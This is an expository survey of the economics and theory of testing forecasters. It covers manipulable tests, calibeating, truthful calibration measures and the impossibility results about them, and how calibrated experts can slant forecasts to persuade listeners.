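Since anyone can become calibrated, a good calibration score is not evidence of knowledge. This led economists to look for tests that ignorant experts can't pass. In *A nonmanipulable test*, Olszewski and Sandroni (2009) describe an expert, Bob, who gives a tester, Alice, a theory before the first day that states the chance of rain after every possible history. Alice needs a test that seldom rejects a true theory. They call such a test *manipulable* if an ignorant Bob can draw his theory at random in a way that makes him very likely to pass, whatever the weather.

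Many natural tests are manipulable. Lehrer showed in 2001 that Bob can still pass if Alice also checks whether forecasts match frequencies on several selected sets of days, such as all days that follow rain. Sandroni in 2003, and later Vovk and Shafer, Olszewski and Sandroni, and Shmaya, extended the result to *prequential* tests, which use only the outcomes and the forecasts Bob's theory gave, not what it would have forecast if the weather had been different. If informed experts can pass such a test, so can ignorant ones, and Barreras and Riascos (2016), in *Screening of Informed and Uninformed Experts*, consider the question of testing a single expert this way "pretty much settled".

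Hart's argument shows why Bob can probably pass any test that ends after a fixed number of days, even if he knows nothing about rain. If he knew the process behind the weather, he could submit it as his theory and would probably pass, because the test rarely rejects the true process. The minimax theorem then guarantees that there is one way of choosing a theory at random that does almost as well whatever the weather. To use it, Bob must know the test beforehand.

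Penalties for failing the test don't deter forecasters who know nothing. Suppose Alice pays Bob $1,000 for a theory and charges him $10,000 if her test rejects it. If Bob can pass with at least 99% probability on every possible sequence, he expects to make at least $900, so he accepts the contract even if he knows nothing.

The known exceptions require a lot from the tester. Dekel and Feinberg constructed a test in 2006 that ignorant experts can't manipulate, but their proof assumes the continuum hypothesis, a statement about infinite sets that can't be proved or refuted from the usual axioms of mathematics. In Olszewski and Sandroni's test, which doesn't need that assumption, Alice fixes a list of weather sequences that comes arbitrarily close to every possible sequence. She marks a neighbourhood around each one, making them so small that Bob's theory gives them almost no probability in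 total. She repeats this with ever smaller neighbourhoods, and rejects the theory if the actual weather falls inside one of them every time but isn't on the list. A true theory passes with probability one.

This test isn't prequential, because the size of the neighbourhoods depends on what Bob's theory predicts for weather that never happened. However Bob randomizes, he is certain to fail on a topologically large set of sequences, but such a set can have very little probability. Olszewski and Sandroni acknowledge that, for any finite list of processes that might produce the weather, Bob can make failure unlikely under every one of them. So the test disproves a general impossibility claim, but it gives an employer little protection.

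*A prequential test for exchangeable theories* (2013) restricts experts to theories in which the order of the outcomes doesn't affect their probability. This restriction lets a tester separate informed experts from ignorant ones with an infinite record, but not with a finite one, however long, even though she can use a finite record to estimate the underlying frequencies as accurately as she likes.

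Alice has a better chance if she can compare two experts. Barreras and Riascos report a result by Al-Najjar and Weinstein that if Alice knows one of the experts is informed, comparing their forecasts will very probably show her which one. Olszewski and Sandroni found that without this assumption, two ignorant experts can both pass a comparative test.

Barreras and Riascos propose a contract that pays each expert the amount by which their Brier score beats their rival's, plus a small bonus. Suppose an ignorant expert thinks the chance of rain could be either 20% or 80%. The safest forecast is 50%, but it loses 0.3² = 0.09 on average against a rival who knows the true chance. With a bonus of 0.05, the ignorant expert expects to lose 0.04 in the worst case. An informed expert always expects to gain at least the bonus.

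The contract therefore deters ignorant experts who judge an offer by its worst case. But an ignorant expert who thinks the rival is probably ignorant too might well accept, and two ignorant experts who give identical forecasts both collect the bonus.

### Testing by the Brier score

These results are why Foster and Hart advise testing experts by their Brier score. An ignorant forecaster can drive the calibration part of the score towards zero, but lowering the refinement part takes some ability to sort the days. In their example, rain usually lasts exactly two days. A forecaster who notices this can put the days after a first rainy day in one bin and the days after a second in another. If the pattern holds 90% of the time, the variance in each bin is 0.09, compared with 0.25 for a coin flip.

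This advice works for comparing forecasters, but not for setting a pass mark that a true theory is sure to meet. Even the best forecaster of coin flips scores 0.25, so Alice can't demand less than that from everyone. She could instead compare Bob's score with the score that his own forecasts imply, since a truthful forecast of *p* has an expected penalty of *p*(1 − *p*). But then Bob can pass by forecasting 50% every day, which implies a score of 0.25 and earns exactly 0.25 whatever the weather. A Brier score is evidence of knowledge only if it beats a baseline, such as another forecaster's score or the score from always forecasting the usual frequency of rain.

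### Calibeating

A forecaster with real knowledge could also use a hedging procedure to become calibrated, but would have to ignore that knowledge. Foster and Hart therefore asked whether a forecaster can gain calibration without losing expertise. This is easy in hindsight, because one can replace each forecast with the frequency of the event across all the occasions when the forecaster stated that probability. Their *calibeating* procedure does nearly the same thing as the forecasts come in, using only the earlier occasions.

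After the ten-day rain record from the first section, for example, the procedure would replace the next 20% forecast with 40%, or the next 90% forecast with 67%.

The procedure can greatly improve the Brier score. The earlier forecaster, who says 75% before every rainy day and 25% before every dry one, has a score of 0.0625. After one use of each label, the procedure replaces 75% with 100% and 25% with 0%, and makes no more errors. If it leaves the first two forecasts unchanged, its score after 1,000 days is 0.000125.

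Foster and Hart guarantee that the new Brier score will be no higher than the refinement part of the old one, apart from an error that vanishes over time. This holds for any weather and any original forecasts, as long as the forecaster uses a limited number of different probabilities. The error arises because the procedure has to use each bin's frequency so far instead of its final frequency. The *i*-th forecast in a bin adds at most 1/*i* to the total squared error for this reason, and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows only as fast as a logarithm. With *b* bins and *t* forecasts, the average excess is at most

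*b* × (ln *t* + 1)/*t*.

For 11 bins, this is 0.087 after 1,000 forecasts and 0.011 after 10,000. These are worst cases, but they mean the guarantee is weak on a short record.

Calibeating and balancing past errors both use the running record, but in opposite ways. Suppose it has rained on more than half of the days with a 50% forecast. A forecaster who balances past errors will then say 50% on days when rain is less likely. The calibeating procedure instead raises the forecast for days like the earlier ones.

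The corrected forecasts may not be calibrated themselves, so someone else could calibeat them in turn. Foster and Hart also have a version with random forecasts that is calibrated and still beats the original forecaster by the same margin. Hu, Tian and Yang (2026), in *Optimal Recalibration of an Online Predictor*, showed how to do both with fewer forecasts. If the original forecaster uses at most about 1/*ε* different probabilities, their method needs on the order of 1/*ε*³ forecasts, ignoring logarithmic factors, to get the ECE down to *ε* and the excess Brier score down to *ε*². The best earlier method needed about 1/*ε*⁴. For *ε* = 0.1, that is 1,000 forecasts instead of 10,000, before constants.

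Hu and colleagues also proved that 1/*ε*³ is the best possible rate for a forecaster who wants an ECE of *ε* and a Brier score at most *ε*² worse than the original. Dagan and colleagues showed that calibration alone can be slightly faster. Keeping the original forecaster's accuracy therefore slows calibration slightly, but an expert can be both calibrated and informed.

### Calibration in human records

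Foster and Hart think forecast hedging is so simple that it may make the good calibration of superforecasters and sites like FiveThirtyEight somewhat less mysterious. They suggested that someone check such forecasters' records for balancing, but no one appears to have published a check since.

The frequencies in different bins give some evidence of whether a forecaster knows anything about the individual questions. If it knows nothing about them and they arrive in no particular order, events will happen at about the same rate in all its bins, so it can be calibrated only by keeping nearly all its forecasts close to that rate. If a forecaster has many forecasts at both 10% and 90%, and both turn out to be about right, hedging is not a plausible explanation. The exception is a sequence with long runs, such as wet and dry seasons, where a forecaster can get both bins right just by following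 recent outcomes.

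## Calibration measures built to resist gaming

One way to stop forecasters from gaming a calibration metric is to replace it with a proper score, such as the Brier score. But a forecaster who correctly gives each coin flip a 50% chance of heads still gets a Brier score of 0.25, so theorists have looked for a measure that goes to zero when the probabilities are correct and gives forecasters no reason to misreport.

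### Completeness and soundness

A measure is *complete* if its value goes to zero for calibrated forecasts, and *sound* if it stays above zero for miscalibrated ones. Gokul and colleagues define both with a source that produces pairs of a forecast *p* and an outcome *y*. The source is calibrated if the event has probability *p* whenever the forecast is *p*. Let *M* be the value of the measure on *T* independent pairs, averaged per forecast. Then the measure is

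- complete if E[*M*] → 0 as *T* grows, for every calibrated source;
- sound if E[*M*] stays above some positive constant for all large *T*, for every miscalibrated source.

Haghtalab and colleagues use a less demanding test, which covers only forecasters who give every event the same probability and forecasters who get every outcome exactly right or exactly wrong.

A truthful calibration measure is easy to design if it doesn't have to be both complete and sound. A measure that is always zero is truthful and complete but not sound, and the Brier score is truthful and sound but not complete.

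The alternating weather from the first section shows why the combination is hard. The Brier score falls steadily as the forecasts move from 50% every day, to 75% before rainy days and 25% before dry ones, and then to perfect foresight. Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025), in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, note that truthful scores in general have to improve in this way. The calibration error, however, has to be near zero for the first forecaster, higher for the second, who is the only miscalibrated one, and zero for the third. They suggest that this apparent conflict may be one reason nobody had found an exactly truthful calibration measure before theirs. Their measure works only if the forecaster sees no outcomes until the end.

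### Scoring random halves of the record

For forecasters who do see outcomes as they go, Haghtalab and colleagues proposed the *Subsampled Smooth Calibration Error*, or SSCE. It is the average smooth calibration error over random subsets of the record:

SSCE = E<sub>*S*</sub> [ max<sub>*w*</sub> Σ<sub>*t* in *S*</sub> *w*(*p<sub>t</sub>*) × (*y<sub>t</sub>* − *p<sub>t</sub>*) ].

Each event has an even chance of being in the subset *S*. The weights *w* satisfy the same constraints as in the smooth calibration error.

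Balancing past errors works because the forecaster knows exactly which gap it has to close. In the earlier example with 300 events, the strategic forecaster brought the gap of its 50% bin to exactly zero. In a random half of that bin, some of the coin flips are missing and so are some of the corrections, so the gap is rarely zero. The expected total errors are:

| | Truthful | Strategic |
|---|---|---|
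| Smooth calibration error | 4.0 | 0 |
| SSCE | 2.8 | 2.1 |

The forecaster still gains about a quarter by balancing, but Haghtalab and colleagues prove that the gain is always limited. On every sequence, the truthful forecaster's expected SSCE is at most a constant times the lowest any strategy can reach. They don't give a value for the constant.

Suppose the events are independent, and let σ be the standard deviation of the number that happen. The truthful forecaster's smooth error is roughly of order σ, since its errors are just the chance deviations of the outcomes. No other forecaster can do much better. Any forecast for an event with probability *q* misses the outcome by at least 1/2 with probability at least *q*(1 − *q*). These probabilities add up to σ², so any forecaster should expect at least about σ² errors that large. Randomly including or excluding each of them shifts the sampled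 gap by about the square root of their number, which is again σ.

Dependent events are harder, because the amount of uncertainty can depend on what has already happened. For instance, a sequence of coin flips might stop as soon as heads are far enough ahead. The full proof handles this by cutting the record into stretches, each with about twice as much uncertainty as the one before.

The SSCE averages over all subsets of events, so the evaluator doesn't have to keep a secret list. If the evaluator draws only one subset to save work, the forecaster must not learn which one until after making the last forecast.

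One drawback is that a perfectly calibrated record no longer scores exactly zero. Its total SSCE can be of order √*T*, though this divided by *T* still goes to zero as *T* grows.

The SSCE greatly reduces an informed forecaster's reason to lie, but an ignorant forecaster can still look calibrated. Haghtalab and colleagues show that a forecaster who knows nothing can keep its total SSCE to order √*T* against an opponent who picks each outcome after seeing all earlier forecasts. A truthful forecaster of coin flips has an error of the same order. No forecaster can guarantee such slow growth for the ECE.

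### Why exact truthfulness is impossible

Haghtalab and colleagues left open whether a measure could be exactly truthful, so that no strategy gains anything. In August 2026, Gokul and colleagues proved that no complete and sound measure can be exactly truthful if the forecaster learns each outcome before the next forecast, even when all the events are independent.

For example, a record might cover ten fair coin flips followed by ten events that are certain to happen. With probability 1/1,024, or about 0.001, all ten flips come up 0. A truthful forecaster's record then looks terrible, because it has ten forecasts of 50% for events that never happened. A strategic forecaster can tell the truth in every other case, but in this one keep forecasting 50% for the last ten events.

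| If all ten flips are 0 | Truthful | Strategic |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts for the ten sure events | 100% | 50% |
| Events among the 50% forecasts | 0 of 10 | 10 of 20 |
| ECE | 0.25 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.125 | 0.25 |

One would expect a calibration measure that ignores the order of events to give the strategic record a lower error here. If it does, the strategic forecaster has a lower expected error overall, because the two forecasters are identical in the other 1,023 cases. For the ECE, this one deviation lowers the expected error by 0.25/1,024, or about 0.00024.

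A designer can't get around the general proof by making the measure depend on order, such as by checking for balancing patterns like ten misses followed by ten hits. The proof uses what cryptographers call a *hybrid argument*, which changes one record into another one step at a time.

In one example, two sources produce forecast-outcome pairs, one calibrated and the other miscalibrated. Half of the time, each source forecasts 50% and the outcome is 0. The other half of the time, the outcome is 1, and the calibrated source forecasts 50% while the miscalibrated source forecasts 100%. A complete and sound measure must give the miscalibrated source a higher expected error once the record is long enough.

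We now replace the calibrated pairs with miscalibrated ones, one at a time from the start of the record. The expected error is higher after all the replacements than before them, so it must rise at some step *m*. That step only changes the forecast for event *m* from 50% to 100% if the event happens. So for at least one sequence of the first *m* − 1 pairs, forecasting 50% for an event that happens gives a lower expected error than forecasting 100%.

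We can turn this opening into a forecasting problem. The events before *m* are coin flips or certainties, matching the forecasts in the opening. Event *m* is certain, and all later events are coin flips. The strategic forecaster tells the truth unless the flips before *m* all come up 0, as they do in the opening. In that case it forecasts 50% for event *m*, which it knows is certain, and its expected error is lower than the truthful forecaster's.

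### How much the impossibility matters

The proof also gives a minimum for the gain. If the coin has probability *q* of coming up 1, some strategy on some sequence gains at least

(1 − *q*)<sup>*T*−1</sup>/(*qT*) × Δ,

where Δ is the difference between the expected errors of the miscalibrated and calibrated sources. With a fair coin and 20 events, the factor in front of Δ is about one in five million. With 100 events, it is about 3 × 10<sup>−32</sup>.

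A smaller *q* makes a run of zeros more likely, so the minimum shrinks more slowly. Gokul and colleagues use this to show that for any number ρ below 1, the largest possible gain eventually exceeds a constant times ρ<sup>*T*</sup>. The gain can become tiny, but not exponentially fast.

No real forecaster would bother to lie for a gain this small, even if it knew the true probabilities well enough to find it, so the theorem is no reason to give up on calibration measures. But the theorem gives only a minimum, and the actual gain under an existing measure such as the ECE can be very large. Since the theorem rules out a gain of zero, designers have to aim for a small one.

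Gokul and colleagues also prove the impossibility for the weaker conditions of Haghtalab and colleagues, provided that truthfulness has to hold for dependent events too. Suppose each event has a 75% chance. Under an exactly truthful measure, the expected error for always saying 50% is at most three times the expected error for always saying 75%. If the error for the correct forecast goes to zero, the error for the wrong one must too, so the measure isn't sound.

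Pahan Dewasurendra independently reached related results in two 2026 manuscripts. According to Gokul and colleagues, the manuscripts also use conditions close to those of Haghtalab and colleagues and require truthfulness for every kind of dependence between events. Gokul and colleagues' main theorem requires truthfulness only for independent events, so it rules out more in that respect.

### Leaving almost nothing to repair

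Gokul and colleagues remove most of the incentive to balance past errors by ignoring errors that are small enough to be due to chance. Their measure is

max(smooth calibration error − τ, 0) + λ × Brier score,

where the smooth error is an average per forecast. The threshold τ and the weight λ are both *T*<sup>−α</sup>, with α between 0 and 1/2, so both go to zero on a long record. This keeps the measure complete and sound.

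With α = 1/4 and 10,000 coin flips, τ and λ are both 0.1. The truthful forecaster's smooth error averages about 0.004, and only a 20-standard-deviation fluctuation would raise it to the threshold. The calibration term is therefore practically always zero, its lowest possible value. Qiao and Zheng's strategy of switching to 52% after a surplus of heads gains nothing here. Its first round worsens the Brier term by 0.000007, so the truthful forecaster does very slightly better.

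The Brier term is needed because the threshold alone gives the same score of zero to everyone below it. Someone who always states the average probability would then do as well as someone who knows the probability of each event. The Brier term also makes the guarantee a relative one. Every forecaster has to pay for the unpredictability of the events, and the truthful forecaster's rare excess over the threshold is tiny compared with that payment. For large *T*, its expected error is at most

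1 + exp(−*T*<sup>1−2α</sup>/64)

times the lowest that any strategy can reach. Haghtalab and colleagues had an unspecified constant in place of this factor.

However, real miscalibration can also fall below the threshold, especially on short records. With 300 forecasts and α = 1/4, the threshold is 0.24. A forecaster who says 70% for fair coin flips has a smooth error of about 0.2, so the calibration term doesn't detect the miscalibration. Only the Brier term reflects it, at 0.070 compared with 0.060 for saying 50%. Choosing α = 0.4 lowers the threshold to 0.10, but raises the upper bound on a liar's gain from the calibration term, ¼ exp(−*T*<sup>1−2α</sup>/32), to 0.23, which makes the guarantee almost worthless.

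The same construction works for other measures that change smoothly with the forecasts, including the distance from calibration and the interval calibration error. But the proven thresholds can be very loose. With 10,000 forecasts, the threshold for the interval calibration error is above 0.98 out of a maximum of 1. The construction doesn't work for an ECE with one bin per stated probability, because a truthful forecaster's ECE can stay large even on a long record, so a threshold that shrinks to zero can't cover it.

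### Measures that protect decision-makers

Smooth measures treat forecasts of 49.9% and 50.1% as nearly the same, but someone who carries an umbrella when the chance of rain is at least 50% acts differently on them. Qiao and Zhao call a measure *decision-theoretic* if a low value guarantees that nobody who acted on the forecasts would have done much better by acting on one fixed probability throughout. Formally, the measure must be at least a constant multiple of the U-calibration error.

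They prove that a complete measure of this kind can't be even roughly truthful on every sequence. Suppose the chance of rain is 50% on the first day. After a rainy day it goes up a little and after a dry day it goes down a little, and each change is half the size of the one before:

| Day | True chance of rain | Weather |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | rain |
| 2 | 50.5% | dry |
| 3 | 50.25% | rain |
| 4 | 50.375% | … |

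The probabilities converge to a final value, and rain followed every probability below that value and none above it. A person who carries an umbrella only when the probability is above that value is wrong every day, so the truthful forecaster's error is of order *T*. If the changes in probability are small enough, a forecaster who ignores them and always says 50% has an error of only order √*T*. Scoring random subsets of days doesn't help, because the person is wrong on every day in every subset.

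U-calibration also gives forecasters a reason to report probabilities closer to 50% than they believe. Suppose an event has a 20% chance on half of the days and an 80% chance on the other half. By chance, it may happen on 21% of the days when a truthful forecaster says 20%. Someone who acts only when the forecast is above 20.5% did nothing on those days and would have done better to act every day. If the forecaster says 40% and 60% instead, there is a wide margin for chance variation on both sides, so almost certainly nobody, whatever their cut-off, would have done better with a fixed probability. This makes the U-calibration error exponentially small in *T*, compared with order √*T* for truthful forecasts, but worsens the Brier score from 0.16 to 0.20. Subsampling doesn't remove this incentive either.

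Qiao and Zhao propose the *step calibration error*, the largest combined gap of all forecasts at or below some cut-off. With 1,000 of these events, the moderating forecaster has a gap of about −100 at the 40% cut-off, while a truthful forecaster has a gap of around 10 by chance. They then average over random subsets, as in the SSCE, to stop forecasters from balancing past errors. The resulting measure is decision-theoretic, and for independent events it is truthful up to a constant factor.

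For dependent events, the impossibility result still applies, but the example behind it depends on unrealistically precise probabilities: after 20 days, the chance of rain is changing by about a millionth of a percentage point. If random noise of size *c* blurs each true probability, the truthful forecaster's error is at most of order √log(1/*c*) times the best possible, plus a term polynomial in log(*T*/*c*). That makes the measure a reasonable choice where people act on the forecasts and nobody can fine-tune the probabilities.

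### When the outcomes arrive only at the end

In the *batch* setting, the forecaster submits all its forecasts before seeing any outcome. It can't respond to a run of ten zeros, so the impossibility proof no longer applies. But withholding the outcomes doesn't prevent gaming by itself. Hartline and colleagues show that under every earlier calibration measure, replacing each forecast with the average forecast never increases the error, whatever the outcomes. This is how Qiao and Valiant's forecaster, who said 55% for 1,000 very different events, got a lower ECE than the truthful one.

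The remedy is surprisingly simple. Square the gap of each bin, add up the squares, and divide by *T*² instead of by the sizes of the bins. For independent events with true probabilities *q* and forecasts *p*, the expected sum of squared gaps is

Σ<sub>bins</sub> (Σ (*p* − *q*))² + Σ *q*(1 − *q*).

The second sum runs over all events and doesn't depend on how the forecasts divide them into bins, because the variances of independent outcomes add. So a forecaster gains nothing by merging bins. The first sum is zero for truthful forecasts and can't be negative, so lying can't lower the total.

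The bins still have to be fine enough to detect miscalibration. If all forecasts went into one bin, someone who swapped the labels 20% and 80% could have no gap. Hartline and colleagues use two bins, split at a boundary, and average the result over all boundaries from 0 to 1. They prove that this *averaged two-bin calibration error* is complete, sound and exactly truthful.

In Qiao and Valiant's example, the expected sum of squared gaps is 165 for both the truthful forecaster and the one who knows the exact average of the batch and always says 55%. If the 1,000 events are instead drawn at random from a larger population with the same mix, the constant forecaster's figure rises to about 248, while the truthful forecaster's stays at 165. The better-informed forecaster then scores better, even though both are calibrated.

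Lu, Wu and colleagues (2025) extend the method to questions with more than two possible answers in *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction*. They find that it needs a correction if the evaluator looks only at the forecaster's top answer and the confidence in it. Suppose a question has ten possible answers, one with a 50% chance and another with 10%. Naming the likely answer at 50% confidence adds 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 to the expected sum, while naming the unlikely one at just over 10% adds only about 0.09, and a lower sum is better. The correction adds one point for each wrong answer, which changes the figures to 0.75 and 0.99 and makes the likely answer the better choice.

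Lu and colleagues also tested whether truthful measures rank real models more consistently. They compared versions of a small image classifier that were trained on different amounts of data, using a standard set of images with 100 categories. Changing from 2,000 bins to 5 reversed the relationship between calibration and predictive quality under the usual confidence-based error, but not under the truthful measures.

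An evaluator who can withhold all outcomes until the forecasts are in can get exact truthfulness, but only with a measure designed for it and only if the events are independent. For example, a forecaster may know that two elections will go the same way, with a 50% chance that the incumbent party wins both. If it says 50% for each, the two errors always have the same sign, and the averaged sum of squared gaps is 1. If it says 21% for one and 79% for the other, the boundary often falls between the two forecasts and puts the errors in separate bins, which lowers the sum to 0.81 even when both results are withheld.

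## Passing a calibration test while withholding or slanting information

Many experts care more about how people act on their forecasts than about their score. A financial analyst who earns a commission on an asset wants clients to buy it, and clients who suspect this may listen only while the analyst's record looks calibrated. *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (Jain and Perchet, 2026) works out how much such an expert can gain while still appearing calibrated.

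### A game between an expert and a listener

In Jain and Perchet's model, the expert knows the true probability of each event, given everything that has happened before. The listener knows neither the process behind the events nor the expert's strategy, and has only the record to go by. Each period has four steps:

1. The expert states a forecast.
2. The listener calculates the calibration error of all earlier forecasts. For yes/no events, this is the ECE multiplied by √2.
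3. If the error is within a set tolerance, the listener takes the forecast at face value and chooses the best action for that probability. Otherwise the listener disregards the forecast, and the expert pays a fixed penalty for that period.
4. Both learn the outcome.

The expert's payoff depends on the listener's action and the outcome, and the expert wants the highest possible average in the long run.

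Their main example is a city where the weather stays the same from one day to the next with probability 0.8. The truthful forecast is therefore 80% after a rainy day and 20% after a dry one. Over a long record, it compares with vaguer and more extreme forecasts as follows:

| Forecasts | How often it rains after each | Calibrated? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful: 80% or 20% | 80%, 20% | yes | 0.16 |
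| Vague: 60% or 40% | 60%, 40% | yes | 0.24 |
| Extreme: 100% or 0% | 80%, 20% | no | 0.20 |

The vague forecaster says 60% on two thirds of the 80% days and one third of the 20% days, chosen at random, and 40% on all other days. After a 60% forecast it rains 2/3 × 80% + 1/3 × 20% = 60% of the time, so the calibration is perfect and the whole loss is in refinement. Saying 50% every day would score 0.25, so the vague forecasts improve on that by only a ninth as much as the truthful ones do.

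The extreme forecaster fails the test even though its Brier score is better than the vague forecaster's. A listener could correct the extreme forecaster's labels afterwards, but nobody can recover the true probabilities from the vague forecasts alone.

The vague forecaster needs only the day's true probability and a random draw, while a forecaster who balances past errors uses the running record.

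### Which forecasts can pass in the long run

A calibrated expert can make forecasts less informative than the true probabilities, but not more informative, because each stated probability has to equal the average true probability of the days on which the expert states it. Pooling days and forecasting each pool's average produces a *mean-preserving contraction* of the truthful forecasts, which moves them closer together without changing their overall average. Jain and Perchet prove that, in the long run, a calibrated expert can produce only such contractions, and can produce any of them that uses finitely many different forecasts. In the weather example, the expert can use any mix of forecasts between 20% and 80% that averages 50%.

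The expert can also blur the forecasts unequally. Suppose a taxi firm issues the forecasts, and customers book a taxi whenever the stated chance of rain is at least 60%. Truthful forecasts would bring bookings on half of the days. The firm can instead say 60% after every rainy day and after half of the dry ones, and 20% on the remaining days. It then rains after (0.5 × 80% + 0.25 × 20%)/0.75 = 60% of the 60% forecasts, and customers book on 75% of the days. The firm can't say 60% on any more of the days with a 20% chance of rain, because that would pull the frequency below 60%.

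Economists call this kind of problem *Bayesian persuasion*, after a 2011 paper by Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow. In their model, a sender commits to a rule for choosing messages before learning the facts. The taxi firm has made no such commitment, so in a single conversation it would say 60% whatever the weather, and sensible customers would ignore it. The calibration test replaces the commitment, because a firm that said 60% every day would soon have a record of rain on only 50% of those days. Jain and Perchet's main theorem is that an informed expert's best long-run payoff equals the payoff with commitment in a version of the model where the "facts" are each day's true probability.

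One example is a financial platform that forecasts whether the market will be high or low. The market stays in the same state from one period to the next with probability 0.95, so the truthful probability of a high market is 95% after a high period and 5% after a low one. Precise forecasts improve the platform's reputation, but users spend more time on the site when forecasts are vague. For some weightings of these two goals, the platform's best strategy among those that are calibrated is to forecast 85% and 15% instead, which worsens its Brier score from 0.0475 to 0.1275.

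### What the theorem assumes

The events have to come from a *stationary ergodic* process, meaning the same statistical pattern holds throughout and long-run frequencies settle at the same values every time the process runs.

The penalty for failing must also be high. Otherwise the expert might sometimes fail on purpose, because this can leave a more favourable mix of outcomes in the periods when the listener believes the forecasts. Jain and Perchet show that a penalty above (1 + √2) × *L* always makes this unprofitable, where *L* measures the size of the expert's payoffs. For a taxi firm that earns 1 per booking whatever the weather, *L* is √2, so a penalty worth about 3.4 bookings per day of failure is enough.

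Finally, the tolerance has to shrink to zero, but slowly enough that an honest expert rarely fails. After a single day, even a truthful 80% forecast is off by at least 0.2. Jain and Perchet prove that a suitable schedule exists for every stationary ergodic process. However, the schedule depends on the process, which the listener is assumed to know nothing about.

If the tolerance stays fixed, the expert can exaggerate forever. *Persuasive Calibration* (Feng and Tang, 2025) studies an expert whose payoff depends only on the forecast and whose ECE must stay within a tolerance. The best strategy overstates high probabilities, understates low ones and is calibrated in between. In the taxi example, each percentage point of permitted ECE lets the firm say 60% on another 2.5% of days, and with a tolerance of 0.1 it can say 60% every day.

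### An expert who knows nothing

An ignorant expert can also pass a calibration test, but has less control over which forecasts come up. Jain and Perchet work out what such an expert can guarantee, up to a small error, using a fine grid of forecasts.

If an opponent chooses the weather, the expert can guarantee only the lowest average payoff among the mixes of forecasts that match the observed frequency of rain. The expert can do better if the weather follows a Markov chain, in which the chance of rain depends only on the last few days. Even without knowing the chain, the expert can then guarantee the payoff from always forecasting the long-run frequency.

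When it rains on half of the days, a taxi firm that doesn't know the weather can't guarantee any bookings, either against an opponent or under a Markov chain, while an informed firm gets bookings on 75% of the days. If it rained on 70% of the days, the uninformed firm could guarantee bookings on about a quarter of the days against an opponent and on nearly every day under a Markov chain. Knowing the weather is therefore worth a lot to the firm in the drier city, although the firm doesn't need to know it to be credible in either city.

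### Should the listener trust calibrated forecasts?

Jain and Perchet defend the listener's trust because it leads to *no regret*, meaning that on days with a given forecast, no other fixed action would have given the listener a better average payoff in the long run. This holds because the stated probability matches the actual frequency, so the best action for one is also the best for the other. *Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2026) proves that calibration is equivalent to having no regret under every bounded utility function, so people with different aims can all follow the same forecasts without regret.

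But no regret is a weak guarantee. Suppose each of the taxi firm's customers gains 2 from a booking if it rains and loses 3 if it doesn't, which makes 60% their break-even point. With truthful forecasts, they gain on average 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 3 = 1 on each day they book, or 0.5 per day overall. With the slanted forecasts, they gain on average 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 3 = 0, so the forecasts are worthless to them. They still have no regret, because staying at home would also have given them zero.

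A customer who remembers yesterday's weather can correct for the slant. When the firm says 60%, it rains 80% of the time if the previous day was rainy and 20% of the time if it was dry. The firm would fail if customers tested its calibration separately on the days that follow rain. In this city, such a test would force the firm to tell the truth, but a customer who knew to run it would have little need for the firm's forecasts.

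Foster and Hart generalize this idea by comparing a forecaster with a reference forecaster. They group days by the pair of forecasts, and define *complete calibeating* as having a Brier score no worse than the refinement of these joint bins. If this holds for every bounded proper score, a listener loses nothing by ignoring the reference forecaster. The taxi firm fails this standard when the reference forecaster just reports yesterday's weather. Jain and Perchet leave open which tests make truthful forecasting optimal in general.

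### Listeners who learn from past payoffs

A listener could also ignore what the forecasts claim and learn from experience which action works best after each one. Many standard learning algorithms are *mean-based*, meaning they rarely choose an action whose past payoffs are well below another's. Jain and Perchet show that an informed expert can still get at least the persuasion payoff against a listener who uses such an algorithm, and sometimes more.

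Their example uses the same weather, with four actions for the listener:

| Chance of rain for which the action is best | Expert's payoff if it rains | Expert's payoff if it stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| Below 25% | 2 | 2 |
| 25–50% | 4 | 0 |
| 50–75% | 0 | 4 |
| Above 75% | 2 | 2 |

No calibrated strategy gives the expert more than 2 on average. For instance, the listener takes the second action only if the chance of rain is at most 50%, so that action gives the expert at most 50% of 4, or 2, on average.

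For the first half of the game, the expert says "low" on the 20% days and "high" on the 80% days, and the listener learns to respond correctly. Then the expert swaps the two words. One eleventh of the way through the second half, the overall frequency of rain after "low" passes 25%, and the listener switches to the second action. The frequency doesn't reach 50% until the end of the game, so the listener keeps choosing that action on days when the chance of rain is 80%. The expert earns 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 on each of these days. The same happens in reverse after "high", and the expert's average over the whole game is 28/11, or about 2.5.

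The listener's average payoff falls from 6.4 in the first half to 3.6 in the second. The average over both halves is 5, which the listener would have earned by ignoring the forecasts and always taking one of the middle actions. A calibration test would have prevented this. If the expert had said 20% and 80% instead of "low" and "high", the forecasts would have failed the test, because it rained after half of the forecasts of each kind.

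### When miscalibration has a price

Guo and Shmaya (2021), in *Costly miscalibration*, replace the pass mark with a penalty that grows with the size of the error. In their model, a platform wants a customer to buy a product. The platform gains 1 from a sale and loses λ times the average distance between its stated probabilities and the true ones, which represents damage to its reputation. The customer can't see the platform's algorithm, but knows how common good products are and what the platform wants.

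If λ, the penalty for false claims, is zero, a customer who wouldn't buy without information never buys, since the platform would always make whatever claim sells best. If λ is high enough, the platform can get essentially the persuasion payoff in almost all such games. A high penalty therefore doesn't lead to full disclosure, because the platform can avoid it by making claims that are true but vague.

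At lower costs, the platform changes what it recommends. In one example, 3/8 of all products are good, 1/2 are poor and 1/8 are terrible. A customer gains 1 from a good product, loses 1 on a poor one and loses 2 on a terrible one.

| λ | Products the platform recommends | Customer buys after a recommendation | Platform's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All good, all terrible and a quarter of poor ones | 80% of the time | 0.5 |
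| 2 or more | All good and three quarters of poor ones | always | 0.75 |

Recommending the terrible products makes the recommended group differ more from the rest. If the platform then recommends an extra 1% of products without justification, its measured miscalibration rises by 0.008, compared with 0.005 for the grouping in the bottom row. With λ at 1, customers can buy 80% of the time without giving the platform an incentive to cheat, compared with only 50% under the other grouping.

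How the penalty grows with the size of the exaggeration also matters. Under the Kullback–Leibler distance, a standard measure in information theory, a tiny exaggeration carries almost no penalty, so the platform always exaggerates. In one equilibrium with λ at 1, it claims an 82% chance that a product is good when the true chance is 50%. Customers know how much to discount the claim, and buy on that basis.

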